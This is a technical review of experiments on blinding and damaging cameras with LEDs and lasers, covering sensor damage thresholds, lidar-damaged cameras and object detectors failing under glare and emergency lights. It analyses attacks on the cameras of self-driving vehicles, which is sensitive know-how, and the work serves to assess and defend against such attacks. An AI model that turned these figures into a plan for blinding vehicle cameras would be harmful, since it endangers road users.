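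Modas and colleagues seem to have misread the original experiment in their survey. They write that a camera typically needs between 1 and 6 seconds to stabilise in new light, but those were the times when the light was switched on and off. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 150 metres in 5 seconds and 9 metres in 0.3 seconds, so the mistake makes the camera's recovery look far more dangerous than it was in the experiment.

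Some of the other results may be real adaptation times. With the white LED, the blinding time ranged from 0.37 to 1.67 seconds. If that light also stayed on for several seconds, the image must have begun to change back while it was still on. All the published times are multiples of 1/30 second, which suggests the video ran at 30 frames per second. The shortest white LED time would then be 11 frames and the 0.3-second recovery 9 frames. Both are close to the typical settling time of fewer than 10 frames that onsemi's datasheets give.

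The results table therefore seems to mix two different measurements. The white LED times may show how quickly the camera adapted, while the infrared times, mostly several seconds long, may largely show when someone switched the light off. This could also explain why Petit and colleagues found that distance had little effect. In the lit room, the times for the infrared matrix were 6.00, 3.17, 4.33 and 1.33 seconds from the nearest distance to the farthest, with no steady trend.

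The curtain affects the correlations too. An almost black image has nearly all its pixels at a few dark levels, and even moderate stray light moves them to other levels. This pushes the correlation towards zero even though the scene contained no object to hide.

The table lists the laser's blinding time as infinity. Petit and colleagues explain that the camera did not recover from the beam, meaning that the correlation did not rise again while they were recording. But they also write that in some cases the camera "never recovers", which sounds like permanent damage. Pham and Xiong (2020), summarizing the result in *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques*, also say that the camera never recovered.

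Other parts of the 2015 paper contradict that reading. It describes the same laser as the most effective way to blind a camera temporarily, and it assumes an attacker who does not damage the device. The infinity sign is best understood to mean that the camera did not recover while the beam was on it. Even this goes slightly beyond the evidence, because each recording lasted only a limited time.

### The 2016 tests

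Yan, Xu and Liu placed a calibration board 1 metre in front of their camera. They aimed a visible LED, a red laser and an infrared LED at the board or at the camera, then examined the images and their tonal distributions.

When the visible LED shone on the board, the centre of the image became so bright that the details there disappeared, and when it shone into the camera, the whole image was lost. The researchers report that the blinding time depended on the distance and the camera's refresh rate, but they give no figures.

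The laser had almost no effect when pointed at the board. It makes a small spot, whereas the LED lit a broad area, and a matt surface scatters the spot's light in all directions, so little of it enters the lens. When pointed at the camera, the laser blinded it completely for about three seconds.

The three seconds are hard to interpret because the paper does not specify how long the laser was on or what marked the end of the blindness. The camera may have adapted while the beam was on, the beam may have stopped, or the image may have taken some time to return after the beam stopped. The figure therefore cannot be compared with the 5.3 seconds or the infinity sign from 2015, even though all three look like measurements of the same thing.

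The team also moved the laser beam about to imitate a hand-held laser or an accidental exposure. The image became less bright than with a fixed beam because the light spent less time on any one part of the sensor. Yan, Xu and Liu say image recognition could still fail, but they don't report using recognition software in the camera tests, so this is their judgement of how the images looked.

In a separate test, the laser left a permanent mark on the sensor.

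The paper is also well known for its tests on a Tesla Model S, but the Tesla results concern the car's ultrasonic sensors and radar. The camera section covers only a camera facing a board and does not describe any effect on a car's display, steering or brakes. The project's web page, USSLab's *Securing Sensors of Self-Driving Vehicles*, makes it easy to assume that the team blinded the Tesla's camera, because it introduces ultrasonic sensors, radars and forward-looking cameras together and then mentions results from the laboratory and from the Tesla.

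### Why the two teams disagreed about infrared light

Blinding a camera with near-infrared light would be harder to notice, because people cannot see that light. According to *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), the sensors typically used in self-driving cars respond to wavelengths from 780 to 1,000 nanometres, while human vision ends at about 760. A filter in front of the sensor can block near-infrared light, so two cameras with similar sensors can react very differently.

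In 2015, infrared LEDs clearly changed the C2-270's image. In 2016, Yan, Xu and Liu saw no effect from an infrared LED, whether they pointed it at the board or at the camera. They assumed that the camera had a filter that let through only a narrow band of wavelengths, which they took as a sign of good hardware. Both teams used an 850-nanometre LED, so wavelength does not explain why their results differed.

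The disagreement is mainly over whether infrared light partly blinded the C2-270 or did not blind it at all. Stottelaar concludes that the camera was sensitive to cheap near-infrared sources but that these could not blind it, whereas a low-power visible laser could. The first experiment in the joint paper is consistent with this, since infrared light never fully blinded the image. But in the second experiment, the authors call the image "almost fully blinded" by the infrared matrix. They also write that the C2-270 could not recognise a vehicle with several LEDs mounted on it, but they give no data for this.

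An infrared filter is a plausible reason. Petit and colleagues suggest adding a removable one as a defence, which implies that the C2-270 did not have an effective filter. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) notes that commercial cameras usually have infrared filters to keep colours accurate, but that some self-driving vehicles use cameras without them to see better in the dark.

Room lighting could also be part of the explanation. In the lit room in 2015, the 850-nanometre LED at full power barely changed the histogram at any distance, with correlations between 0.977 and 0.997 in the checkerboard test. A team that tested the C2-270 only under those conditions might also have reported no effect. Yan, Xu and Liu do not give the light level in their laboratory. But a filter is the more likely explanation, because an unfiltered camera would normally show at least a bright spot where the LED was,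 and they report seeing no effect at all.

Nobody can check this without knowing which camera was used, and Pham and Xiong point out that the 2016 paper does not identify it. Neither team measured how much infrared light reached the sensor through the lens and any filter. The results therefore apply to the two cameras tested and don't settle whether car cameras in general are vulnerable to infrared light.

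Some newer cameras still respond to near-infrared light. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, an infrared attack on traffic signs succeeded 79.8% to 98% of the time while a car drove past at up to 30 km/h. The attack could not have worked if a filter had blocked the light.

### Tests on newer cameras

Few of the later experiments used automotive cameras. In their 2024 review, Kühr and colleagues found that tests with real hardware often relied on smartphones or semi-professional cameras. Their own stop sign test added a neural detector, which both earlier studies lacked, but used a Raspberry Pi camera. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) followed the 2016 laser method to blind the depth camera of a research vehicle called QCar.

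In the recent experiment closest to the C2-270 test, Domeke and colleagues tested the comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs OpenPilot software, while the car was parked. They used pulsed light, which disrupts the merging of HDR exposures, so the experiment did not test ordinary blinding with a steady beam.

They measured the region around each object as well as the whole image, so averaging could not hide a change to a small object, as it could in the 2015 method. In 23% of frames, the region around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker than in the comparison video. In the worst frame, the contrast between the cone and its background, relative to noise, fell by 90.8%. The image as a whole never darkened by 50%, and its median brightness rose by 86.6%.

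The same light brightened the areas around a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian, and even in the worst frame their contrast with the background was higher than in the comparison video. A single figure for how badly the light affected the camera would not have shown that the effect varied between objects.

OpenPilot's display normally showed a green path when the road was clear and a red, blocked path when an object was present, but under the pulsed light it showed neither. As with the blank display in 2015, this could mean that the software failed to interpret the scene or that it withheld its output because it detected a problem. Domeke and colleagues did not have access to the software's internal detections and do not attribute the missing path to any particular part of the software.

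They did use steady light on seven other cameras, none made for cars, to compare it with the pulses. One was a Wyze home security camera, which switches on its spotlight or infrared mode when it detects that a scene is too dark. Steady light raised the median brightness from 11.2 to 68.2 but never triggered this response in ten trials. Pulsed light changed the brightness less but triggered the response every time.

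## How laser heating damages an image sensor

Besides their blinding tests, Yan, Xu and Liu shone a laser straight into a camera at close range for a few seconds. A black curve appeared in the image and stayed after they switched the laser off. They concluded that the damage was permanent and that only a new sensor chip would fix it.

The mark is the paper's only evidence of damage. The paper shows one damaged sensor and gives no laser power, temperature measurement or inspection of the chip. It attributes the damage to rapid heating but says that thermal stress raises the temperature, which reverses cause and effect. The laser heats one small spot more than its surroundings, and the hot material expands against the cooler material around it. The resulting stress can crack thin layers or peel them apart.

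The paper also mentions avalanche breakdown, an electrical failure in which a strong electric field accelerates electrons until they knock more electrons loose. The paper does not establish whether heating or avalanche breakdown made the mark.

Broken readout wiring typically disables whole rows or columns, which leaves straight lines. The curved mark looks more like the track of a bright spot that moved across the sensor as the laser or the camera shook. If so, each pixel was in the beam for much less than the few seconds the test lasted.

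### From light to heat

The sensor is the most vulnerable part of a camera because the lens gathers light over its whole opening and focuses it onto a tiny spot. Westgate and James (2022) note in *Visible-Band Nanosecond Pulsed Laser Damage Thresholds of Silicon 2D Imaging Arrays* that the irradiance at a pixel can be a million or more times that at the front of the lens.

Silicon absorbs visible light strongly. Yan, Xu and Liu give absorption coefficients of 1,000 to 100,000, presumably per centimetre. At those values, silicon absorbs most of the light within 0.1 to 10 micrometres of the surface, and nearly all of the light's energy becomes heat.

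The heat then flows into the rest of the chip. In silicon, it takes roughly a microsecond to spread 10 micrometres. When a steady beam comes on, heat at first arrives faster than it can spread, so the spot gets hotter. The growing temperature difference drives more heat outwards, until the flow balances what the laser delivers. At the centre of an evenly lit spot on a thick block of material, the temperature then levels off at

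temperature rise = absorbed power ÷ (π × thermal conductivity × spot radius)

If nothing melts, chars or cracks at that temperature, the material can survive the beam for a long time.

In many image sensors, metal wiring and glass-like insulation lie on top of the silicon, and colour sensors also have plastic filters. The insulation conducts heat about a hundred times worse than silicon, so a light-absorbing layer above it can get much hotter than the silicon underneath.

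Burgess, Hill and colleagues (2018) provide the best support for the heating explanation in *Modelled and experimental laser-induced sensor damage thresholds to continuous wave infrared sources*. They measured the damage thresholds of commercial cameras for infrared exposures from microseconds to continuous light. A simple thermal model matched the measurements closely enough that they propose using it to predict thresholds for other exposure times and wavelengths.

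### Heat damage and electrical breakdown

Schwarz, Ritt and colleagues (2017) explain in *Laser-induced damage threshold of camera sensors and micro-optoelectromechanical systems* that laser exposures of a millisecond or longer mainly melt or vaporise material. Pulses of nanoseconds or less can instead cause dielectric breakdown, in which the light's electric field is strong enough to turn an insulator into an electrically conducting plasma. The breakdown then causes heat, shock and mechanical damage.

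Measurements on one colour camera gave very different damage thresholds for pulsed and continuous laser light. For 10-nanosecond pulses, the estimated threshold was 0.035 joules per square centimetre at the sensor. For continuous light lasting a quarter of a second, the threshold was 57 kilowatts per square centimetre, or about 14,000 joules per square centimetre in total. The continuous beam therefore had to deliver about 400,000 times as much energy to cause damage, although the pulse was about 60 times as intense.

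Heat flow explains much of this difference. Most of the energy from the continuous beam flows away into the chip during the exposure, whereas a 10-nanosecond pulse ends before its heat can spread far.

Laser pulses can also damage a sensor by heating it. Westgate and James describe nanosecond damage as thermal and say the heat breaks electrical connections or fuses ones that should be separate. This is compatible with the breakdown explanation, which Schwarz and colleagues say applies especially to highly transparent materials. A green pulse could break down the transparent insulation and also heat the silicon below it, which absorbs green light.

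### Thresholds for continuous light

Schwarz and colleagues tested monochrome and colour versions of two sensors with green light (532 nanometres). One was the MT9V024, whose auto-exposure loop was described earlier, and it was tested in industrial cameras, not car cameras. It is a CMOS sensor, the type in nearly all modern cameras, which has an amplifier in each pixel. The other was a CCD, an older type that shifts the charge from pixel to pixel to a shared amplifier.

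The researchers focused the laser onto one spot on the sensor for 0.25, 1, 5 or 10 seconds. They then compared images of an evenly lit surface taken before and after the exposure. Whether or not they found damage, they moved to a fresh spot, raised the power and repeated the test.

A pixel counted as damaged if its output had changed by 10%. Such a small change would be hard to notice in an ordinary photograph, so the thresholds mark the first measurable damage, not the point where the camera stops working.

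They also estimated each threshold from the size of the damaged areas. A laser beam is brightest in the middle, so the area above the threshold grows as the power rises. For a beam with the usual bell-shaped (Gaussian) profile, the radius r of that area follows

r² = (w² ÷ 2) × ln(E ÷ threshold)

where w is the beam radius and E the irradiance at the centre. Extending the measured trend back to a radius of zero gives the threshold. The table shows both kinds of result, in kilowatts per square centimetre at the sensor surface:

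| Sensor | First damage seen, 0.25 s | First damage seen, 10 s | Estimated threshold, 0.25 s | Estimated threshold, 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monochrome CMOS | 85 | 49 | 75 | 48 |
| Colour CMOS | 46 | not given | 57 | not given |
| Monochrome CCD | 163 | 139 | 146 | 95 |
| Colour CCD | 16 | 9 | 14 | 8 |

The two methods do not always agree. For the monochrome CCD, the estimated threshold for 10 seconds is 95, but the researchers saw no damage below 135. For the colour CMOS sensor, they saw damage at 46, below the estimate of 57. The thresholds could therefore easily be off by a third.

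An f/2 lens pointed at the midday sun produces roughly 0.3 kilowatts per square centimetre on the sensor, about a thirtieth of the lowest laser irradiance that caused damage.

The gap between blinding and damage is much larger still. The example pixel in the first section saturates at about 5.5 microwatts per square centimetre with a 10-millisecond exposure, and the colour CMOS sensor first showed damage at 8 billion times that level. With a 20-microsecond exposure, the pixel would saturate at a level 500 times higher, but damage would still begin at about 17 million times the new level. These ratios roughly fit the six to nine orders of magnitude given in *Learning to See Through Dazzle*.

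Making the exposure 40 times as long lowered the irradiance at which damage first appeared by only 42% for the monochrome CMOS sensor and 15% for the monochrome CCD. If damage depended on the total energy, the irradiance needed would have fallen to a fortieth. A much smaller drop would be expected from heat flow, because the heated spot nearly reaches its final temperature long before a quarter of a second has passed. The measured decrease could come from slower processes, such as the whole chip warming up.

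### Dark pixels, white pixels and colour filters

Continuous laser light left dark spots. The damaged pixels still worked but were less sensitive, so the damage was visible in images of a bright surface but not in the dark. The 10-nanosecond pulses left white pixels that were visible both in bright images and in the dark. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that the pulses changed the silicon or its insulation, letting current leak into the pixels.

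The black curve in the 2016 test looks more like damage from continuous light. This fits an exposure of several seconds and makes heating a more likely cause than electrical breakdown.

Continuous light damaged colour sensors more easily than monochrome ones. With a 0.25-second exposure, the colour CMOS sensor was damaged at about half the irradiance that its monochrome counterpart withstood, and the colour CCD at a tenth. The likely cause is the Bayer colour filter, which is usually made of plastic and absorbs light by design.

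In pulsed tests, Schwarz and colleagues estimated a damage threshold of 0.035 joules per square centimetre for the colour CMOS sensor and 0.076 for the monochrome one. They take the colour sensor's lower threshold as a sign that damage in colour cameras begins in the Bayer filter.

Some of their other results make this less certain. In the CCDs, pulsed damage first appeared at almost the same level with and without a filter (0.034 and 0.032). The white pixels are also hard to explain by filter damage alone, because a burnt filter can change how much light reaches a pixel but cannot make the pixel appear white in the dark. The pulses must therefore also have damaged the electronics below.

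The filter explanation fits the continuous-light results better. A scorched filter would darken a pixel in bright images and have no effect in dark ones, as the researchers saw.

After weak pulses, most damaged pixels in the colour CMOS camera looked green. Westgate and James saw the same and attribute it to the laser's green light, most of which passed through the green filters to the pixels below. The red and blue filters absorbed enough of it to protect the pixels beneath them.

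### How the sensor's construction matters

Westgate and James compared CCDs with two kinds of CMOS sensor. In a front-illuminated sensor, light passes the wiring before it reaches the light-sensitive silicon. In a back-illuminated sensor, the manufacturer turns the silicon over and thins it so that light reaches the sensitive layer before the wiring. Many newer cameras, including those in most phones, use the back-illuminated design because the wiring doesn't block incoming light.

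Researchers fired single 9-nanosecond green laser pulses at each sensor in the laboratory and calculated the energy per area that would cause some damage 95% of the time. It was similar for all the sensors, at 0.067 to 0.091 joules per square centimetre, so turning the silicon over did not prevent the first damaged pixels.

Whether a sensor survived stronger pulses depended heavily on its type. The CCDs failed completely at 1.6 to 2.7 joules per square centimetre and the front-illuminated CMOS sensor at 7.6. The back-illuminated sensor still worked at 129, the most the equipment could deliver, although it had a large cluster of dead pixels. Westgate and James think the silicon in front of its wiring protects the wiring from the laser.

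In outdoor tests, a single pulse destroyed the back-illuminated sensor only at thousands of joules per square centimetre. This figure is probably too high, because air turbulence spreads the beam and the researchers did not correct for it. The outdoor level for first damage, measured by the same method, was about two and a half times the laboratory level, so turbulence probably accounts for only a small part of the difference between the two designs.

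At low energies, firing five pulses in a row did not enlarge the damaged area much more than a single pulse did, but at high energies each extra pulse made the damage considerably worse. The pulses came only ten times a second, so the sensor had plenty of time to cool between them. Lidars fire far more often, so these results do not rule out heat building up from a lidar's pulses.

All of these results are for laser pulses. A continuous beam heats the chip differently, and Westgate and James did not test whether back-illuminated sensors withstand continuous beams any better.

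### Could a laser pointer have made the 2016 mark?

Schwarz and colleagues' thresholds make it possible to check how plausible the 2016 result is. In the United States, 5 milliwatts is the legal limit for laser pointers. The continuous beam in their experiment had an effective area of 2.59 millionths of a square centimetre on the sensor. A 5-milliwatt beam focused onto that area would produce

0.005 watts ÷ 0.00000259 square centimetres ≈ 1,900 watts per square centimetre

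or 1.9 kilowatts per square centimetre. This is lower than every level at which continuous light caused damage in the study. Even the most fragile sensor, the colour CCD, showed no damage below 5.5.

*If your camera is hit by a laser beam*, a guidance page for people who attend laser shows, estimates that the eye's lens would concentrate the light from a 5-milliwatt pointer to 440 watts per square centimetre. If a camera lens focused the light equally well, the intensity would be far below the damage thresholds. But the page warns that the assumption of equal focusing may be wrong, since relatively weak lasers have reportedly damaged cameras when people aimed them straight into the lens.

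An ordinary pointer would therefore be unlikely to leave a permanent mark under the conditions in Schwarz and colleagues' laboratory. The laser in the 2016 test may have been more powerful than an ordinary pointer, or the unnamed camera may have had an unusually fragile sensor.

The lens may also have focused the beam onto a smaller spot. Schwarz and colleagues used a lens at f/5.6, and many small cameras have lenses with lower f-numbers, which can focus light more tightly. If the spot is half as wide, the same power gives four times the irradiance.

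The thresholds do not carry over directly to a smaller spot, however. According to the formula for steady heating, halving the spot's width at the same laser power quadruples the irradiance but only doubles the temperature rise, because heat escapes more easily from a small spot. A smaller spot can therefore withstand a higher irradiance. Without knowing the laser's power and spot size, nobody can tell whether the 2016 result agrees with the later measurements. The mark is good evidence that the sensor was damaged, but the test doesn't show much about how easily other car cameras would be damaged.

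### Cameras damaged by vehicle lidars

Yan, Xu and Liu suggest that nearby lidars could cause similar damage by accident. The best-known report comes from the CES technology show in Las Vegas in January 2019. Jit Ray Chowdhury, an engineer at the self-driving company Ridecell, photographed a car with a working lidar made by AEye. According to PetaPixel's *Man’s $1,998 Camera Fried by Self-Driving Car Laser* (2019), all his later photographs had two bright purple spots and horizontal and vertical lines across the whole frame.

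AEye's chief executive, Luis Dussan, did not deny that the lidar could have damaged the camera. He said lasers occasionally cause "thermal damage" to camera sensors, and the company offered to pay for the camera.

According to PetaPixel, Chowdhury told the news site Ars Technica that the spots were still there when he put the lens cap on. This damage resembles the damage from pulsed lasers in Schwarz and colleagues' tests, which was also visible in the dark. Lidars of this kind also use pulses. The comparison is loose, because the laboratory laser was green and the lidar's was infrared.

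The evidence that the lidar caused the damage is circumstantial. The BBC's *Driverless car laser ruined camera* reports that Chowdhury first thought he had broken the camera himself. He blamed the lidar that night, after reading about sensor damage and looking through his pictures again. *US: Autonomous car lidar said to damage camera sensor* reports that he later could not find the camera, and quotes the laser expert Jeff Hecht, who pointed out that without it, the nature, time and cause of the damage remain unknown.

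Such damage seems to be rare. Chowdhury said he had photographed almost all other lidars up close without harm. Brad Templeton, in *Longwave LIDAR burns out camera sensor*, writes that thousands of photographers have taken pictures of lidars with similar wavelengths without damage. AEye told Templeton that Chowdhury might have held the camera right up against the lidar. The published photographs were taken from further away, but Chowdhury had also gone close at times.

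The second case, from 2025, has better evidence. Someone filmed the roof-mounted lidar of a Volvo EX90 with a smartphone, and a trail of coloured specks appeared in the video as the lidar came into view. Ismail (2025), in *Volvo EX90’s Lidar Sensor Will Fry Your Phone’s Camera*, notes that the specks vanished when the person zoomed out and the phone switched to another lens with its own sensor. This suggests that the specks came from one sensor rather than from a reflection or a software fault. Unlike in the CES case, the video recorded the moment the specks appeared.

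Volvo had already warned in *Lidar detection and limitations*, a page of the EX90's manual, that the lidar may damage some cameras, including those in smartphones, and that people should not point a camera directly at it. Volvo told Ismail that close-ups were the problem and that a filter over the lens could help. Camera makers give similar warnings. Sony's *Can the camera image sensor be damaged by laser?* advises users never to expose a lens directly to laser beams.

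Neither of the damaged cameras was a vehicle camera. In *Are Lidar Lasers for Autonomous Vehicles Safe?* (2021), Park described damage to the cameras of self-driving vehicles as speculation that nobody had conclusively proven. The phone video does not conclusively prove it either.

Ismail suggests that backup cameras are safer because they usually have ultra-wide-angle lenses. This makes sense if the beam is wider than the lens. At the same f-number, a lens with a third of the focal length has an opening a third as wide, so it collects a ninth of the light and focuses it onto a spot of about the same size. But some cars have forward cameras with a narrow field of view, and their longer lenses collect more light.

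The risk to a camera also depends on the lidar's wavelength. A contributor to the photography forum thread *Volvo EX90 LiDAR* explains that the infrared filters in colour cameras reflect infrared light up to about 1,100 nanometres, so they should stop most of the light from a 905-nanometre lidar. According to The Autopian, the EX90's lidar works at 1,550 nanometres, and a filter designed only for shorter wavelengths may let that light through.

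Silicon hardly absorbs light at 1,550 nanometres, so the damage is harder to explain. The Autopian says the focused light overheats the sensor. Most of the heat may come from the metal wiring or another layer that absorbs infrared light, but neither case included an examination of the chip that could confirm this.

The EX90's lidar may become less of a concern. Volvo began building the car without it in 2025, partly because of limited supply, according to Volvo Cars' *EX90 and ES90 vehicles without lidar*. Volvo has since ended its partnership with the supplier, Luminar, and dropped the planned lidar functions, according to AutoTechInsight's *Volvo pays US$1,900 to Norwegian EX90, ES90 owners over lidar drop*. But cars with the lidar are already on the road, and other manufacturers still use lidars.

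### Why an eye-safe laser can harm a camera

AEye described its lidar as safe for human eyes, and The Autopian reports that the EX90's lidar is classed as eye-safe. This is consistent with the reports of damaged cameras, because eye-safety rules only cover eyes. *Laser Safety Calculations for Imaging Sensors* explains that these rules set a maximum irradiance at the cornea, the front surface of the eye. The limit accounts for how the eye focuses light, and human eyes are similar enough for one set of limits to work for everyone. Cameras combine lenses and sensors in many different ways, so the same light at the front of the lens can produce very different irradiances at the sensor.

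This difference is larger for lidars at 1,550 nanometres. The front parts of the eye absorb most light at this wavelength before it reaches the retina, so eye-safety rules allow a much stronger laser than at 905 nanometres. A camera's glass lens does not protect the sensor in the same way.

Ismail quotes the trade site Lidar News, which gives a different reason: the eye is less sensitive to near-infrared light. That cannot be the whole explanation, because people can hardly see 905-nanometre light either, yet it reaches the retina.

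Dussan said that cameras are up to 1,000 times more sensitive to lasers than eyes, but the reports give no measurement to support this. According to the guidance page for laser shows, cameras are at greater risk than eyes because their lenses may collect more light and focus it more tightly, and because their sensors are easier to damage.

The second reason fits poorly with the results for continuous visible light. A pointer at the US legal limit produces 440 watts per square centimetre on the retina, by the page's own estimate. All four sensors that Schwarz and colleagues tested withstood more than ten times that irradiance. For this kind of light, the lens is probably a more important reason than the sensor.

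Camera sensors have no equivalent of the eye-safety limits, as the guidance page notes. Chowdhury wanted lidar companies to state how safe their products are for cameras, such as by listing safe distances for different lens openings. *Laser Safety Calculations for Imaging Sensors*, published later in 2019, proposes a way to work this out by converting a sensor's damage threshold into a maximum irradiance at the front of the lens, where a user can measure it with a power meter. The calculation needs the threshold for the particular sensor, which manufacturers do not usually publish.

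## Why object detectors fail on overexposed images

Whether a driving system misses a pedestrian depends on the object detector as well as the camera. The usual explanation for detector failure starts with clipping, in which the camera records different brightnesses as the same value. Edges and textures disappear in the clipped areas, so the detector's network has less evidence for the object, and the object's confidence score falls below the detection threshold.

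The first two steps follow from arithmetic. The other two depend on the particular network and on what else is in the image, so they have to be tested by experiment.

### From clipping to a missed detection

The table shows twelve pixels at the edge between a stop sign's red face (the two left pixels in each row) and a white letter (the two right pixels). The camera is the one from the earlier example, with a maximum pixel value of 4,095. Glare adds the same amount of light to every pixel.

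| No glare | Glare adds 3,000 | Glare adds 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 600, 620, 1,800, 1,810 | 3,600, 3,620, 4,095, 4,095 | 4,095, 4,095, 4,095, 4,095 |
| 590, 610, 1,790, 1,820 | 3,590, 3,610, 4,095, 4,095 | 4,095, 4,095, 4,095, 4,095 |
| 610, 600, 1,810, 1,800 | 3,610, 3,600, 4,095, 4,095 | 4,095, 4,095, 4,095, 4,095 |

Without glare, the letter is about 1,200 brighter than the face. The weaker glare pushes only the letter past the maximum, which shrinks the difference to about 490. The stronger glare pushes everything past the maximum, so the letter no longer stands out from the face.

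Many detectors begin with small filters that slide across the image. A simple edge filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, so at the edge of the letter it gives about 1,200, then 490, then 0. Later layers combine edges into corners, letters and outlines, and eventually whole objects. Inside a completely white area, each filter gives the same output everywhere, whether there is a sign or a wall behind the glare. The rim of the white area produces a strong edge, but it has the shape of the glare.

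At the end, the network adds up its evidence for each label and turns the total into a score. Many detectors use the logistic function:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

where z is the total evidence. This curve is almost flat at the top and steep in the middle. If glare halves z from 8 to 4, the score only drops from 0.9997 to 0.98. If it lowers z from 1 to −1, the score drops from 0.73 to 0.27, which is below a threshold of 0.5. An object can therefore lose much of its evidence with hardly any change in its score, and then vanish after a small further loss.

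### Lost information and unfamiliar information

If glare saturates every pixel that a stop sign covers, the image is the same as it would be without the sign. A detector that uses only this image must therefore give the same output in both cases. If it reports a sign, it is inferring one from the surroundings and would also report one if the spot were empty. Better training can improve that inference but cannot recover the image data lost to glare.

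Restoration software has the same limit. *Learning to See Through Flare* (Peng, Gemar and colleagues, 2025) models a laser-dazzled camera whose pixels saturate before any software receives the image. The paper describes its restoration network as inpainting the saturated area, which means filling it with plausible content.

Light that does not saturate the pixels preserves the differences in brightness between them. If glare adds 2,000 to each pixel in the table, the letter is still 1,200 brighter than the face. The image looks washed out, and a detector trained on clear images may do badly on it, but training on such images may help because the information is still there. For example, the flare-removal paper *FlareX* (2025) shows images in which a detector missed bicycles and motorcycles behind flare but found them once software had removed the flare. The software could hardly have placed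 a bicycle in the right spot unless the original image contained a trace of it.

Flare removal works less well when flare covers more of the image. *LightsOut* (2025) also improved detection with the YOLOv11 detector by removing flare, but lists images with large areas of flare among its main failures. Both papers illustrate the effect on detection with example images, so they do not show how often flare causes a detector to miss an object.

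Many real cases fall between complete loss and a washed-out image. A red laser can saturate the red pixels while the green and blue ones still record the letters on a sign. Information that tone mapping removed from the finished image may survive in the sensor's raw data. Only information saturated at the sensor is permanently lost from that frame, and an earlier frame may still contain it.

### The Munich stop sign test

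The stop sign test by Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, which earlier sections drew on, follows the whole chain from light to score. The sign stood 10 metres from the camera, with a laser directly below it pointing at the lens. The researchers ran a detector of the R-CNN type on a normal image, a blinded image, and a blinded image taken with the camera's HDR mode on. They list these scores:

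| Object | Normal | Blinded | Blinded, with HDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign above the laser | 0.9996 | not detected | 0.9895 |
| Reference stop sign | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.9995 |
| Building, labelled as a train | not detected | 0.9923 | 0.9672 |

A local loss of detail around the laser is more likely to have hidden the first sign than auto-exposure is. Auto-exposure would have darkened the whole image, so the reference sign's score would probably have dropped too.

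With HDR, the sign's score recovered to 0.9895, close to the 0.9996 it had without the light. But the odds in favour of the label were still much lower, at about 94 to 1 instead of about 2,500 to 1. A somewhat stronger light might therefore have hidden the sign again, even with HDR.

Kühr and colleagues compared the area around the sign in the two blinded images, one colour at a time, to see what HDR had changed. Many red pixels had the same value in both images because they were saturated. The saturated area in green and blue was much smaller with HDR. They think this stronger separation of colours could explain why the detector found the sign again.

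The colours of a stop sign make this plausible. Its red face and white letters both reflect red light well, so the camera's red pixels record them at similar brightness even without a laser. Most of the contrast between them is in green and blue, where HDR helped most.

The test has only one scene, and the paper gives one score per object for each condition. The test also has no HDR image with the laser off, which would show how HDR mode alone affects the scores. The camera's HDR images have a quarter as many pixels as its full-size normal images, so the images compared may also have differed in resolution. Many detectors shrink large images before processing them, which would make this difference matter less.

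### How blinding adds false objects

The false train is as important as the missing sign. The detector did not report a train in the normal image, so something about the blinded image caused the false detection. HDR brought back the sign but lowered the train's score only to 0.9672, which is still above any ordinary threshold.

Kühr and colleagues do not explain why the detector reported a train. One possible reason is that COCO, a widely used collection of training images, has labels for trains and stop signs but not for buildings. A detector trained on COCO should leave a building unlabelled, but only does so if the evidence for every label stays weak. Glare changes colours and adds edges, which can strengthen the evidence for a wrong label.

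Long before modern detectors, Durécu, Vasseur and colleagues tested pattern recognition software on images from dazzled cameras. Their paper, *Assessment of laser-dazzling effects on TV cameras* (2007), reports that dazzling kept the software from recognising well-defined symbols and also created many false alarms. In *FlareX*, flare made a detector label bicycles as motorcycles, a milder error because the detector still reported something on the road.

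Glare can also make distance-measuring software detect obstacles that aren't there. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) studied a robot that maps free and blocked space from depth images. With the standard method, the false-obstacle rate rose from 0.009 without glare to 0.168 under moderate glare and 0.432 under severe glare. Emergency stops rose from 0.12 to 6.84 per 10 metres. The robot had no object detector, so these rates do not carry over to cars, but they show that a blinded system can stop unnecessarily as well as fail to stop.

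### Emergency lights and unstable scores

*PaniCar* has the most detailed measurements of how bright lights affect detection scores. It investigates why Teslas on Autopilot had crashed into parked emergency vehicles. The researchers filmed cars with flashing roof lights and ran four detectors on the videos. Three, YOLO, SSD and RetinaNet, find objects in a single step. The fourth, Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that may contain an object and then labels them.

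In a video from a Tesla Model 3's front camera, all the detectors gave the parked car a steady score above 0.9 while its lights were off. When the lights were flashing, the scores of YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN fluctuated, at times falling below 0.4. In the paper's most striking pair of frames, SSD's score for the car was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. The second frame was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how far the score usually falls.

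The scores rose and fell in time with the lights. On footage from one dashcam, the scores of all four detectors had a peak at about 1.3 cycles per second, but only while the lights were on. A light sensor pointed at the same lights measured the same frequency. This is good evidence that the flashing caused the swings.

The seven commercial systems in the test, including the Tesla, supplied only the videos. The detectors were public models trained on COCO, and the researchers had no access to the systems' own software. The study therefore shows that the effect appears with many cameras, but not that the seven products fail to detect emergency vehicles. The researchers acknowledge that their results may not apply to Tesla's own detectors.

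The researchers also ran three detectors on videos of real emergency vehicles from YouTube:

| Detector | Average score | Share of scores above 0.5 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 71% | 28% |
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 51% | 24% |
| SSD | 0.49 | 47% | 23% |

With a threshold of 0.5, SSD would discard more than half of these detections and Faster R-CNN less than a third. At 0.8, the three detectors are almost equally poor, so Faster R-CNN's advantage depends on the threshold. Some of the low scores probably have other causes, such as darkness or poor video quality, but these can't be separated from the effect of the lights without footage of the same vehicles with their lights off.

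Detection also depended on which lights were used. The team filmed seven flashing patterns from a blue set of lights and seven from a red-and-blue set. Faster R-CNN still found the car in about 90% of frames with the blue set, at a strict threshold of 0.9, but about 20% of its scores were below 0.4 with the red-and-blue set. The two sets may have differed in brightness or in how they flashed. Colour is probably not the reason, since blue, yellow and red lights all made the scores unstable in a separate test.

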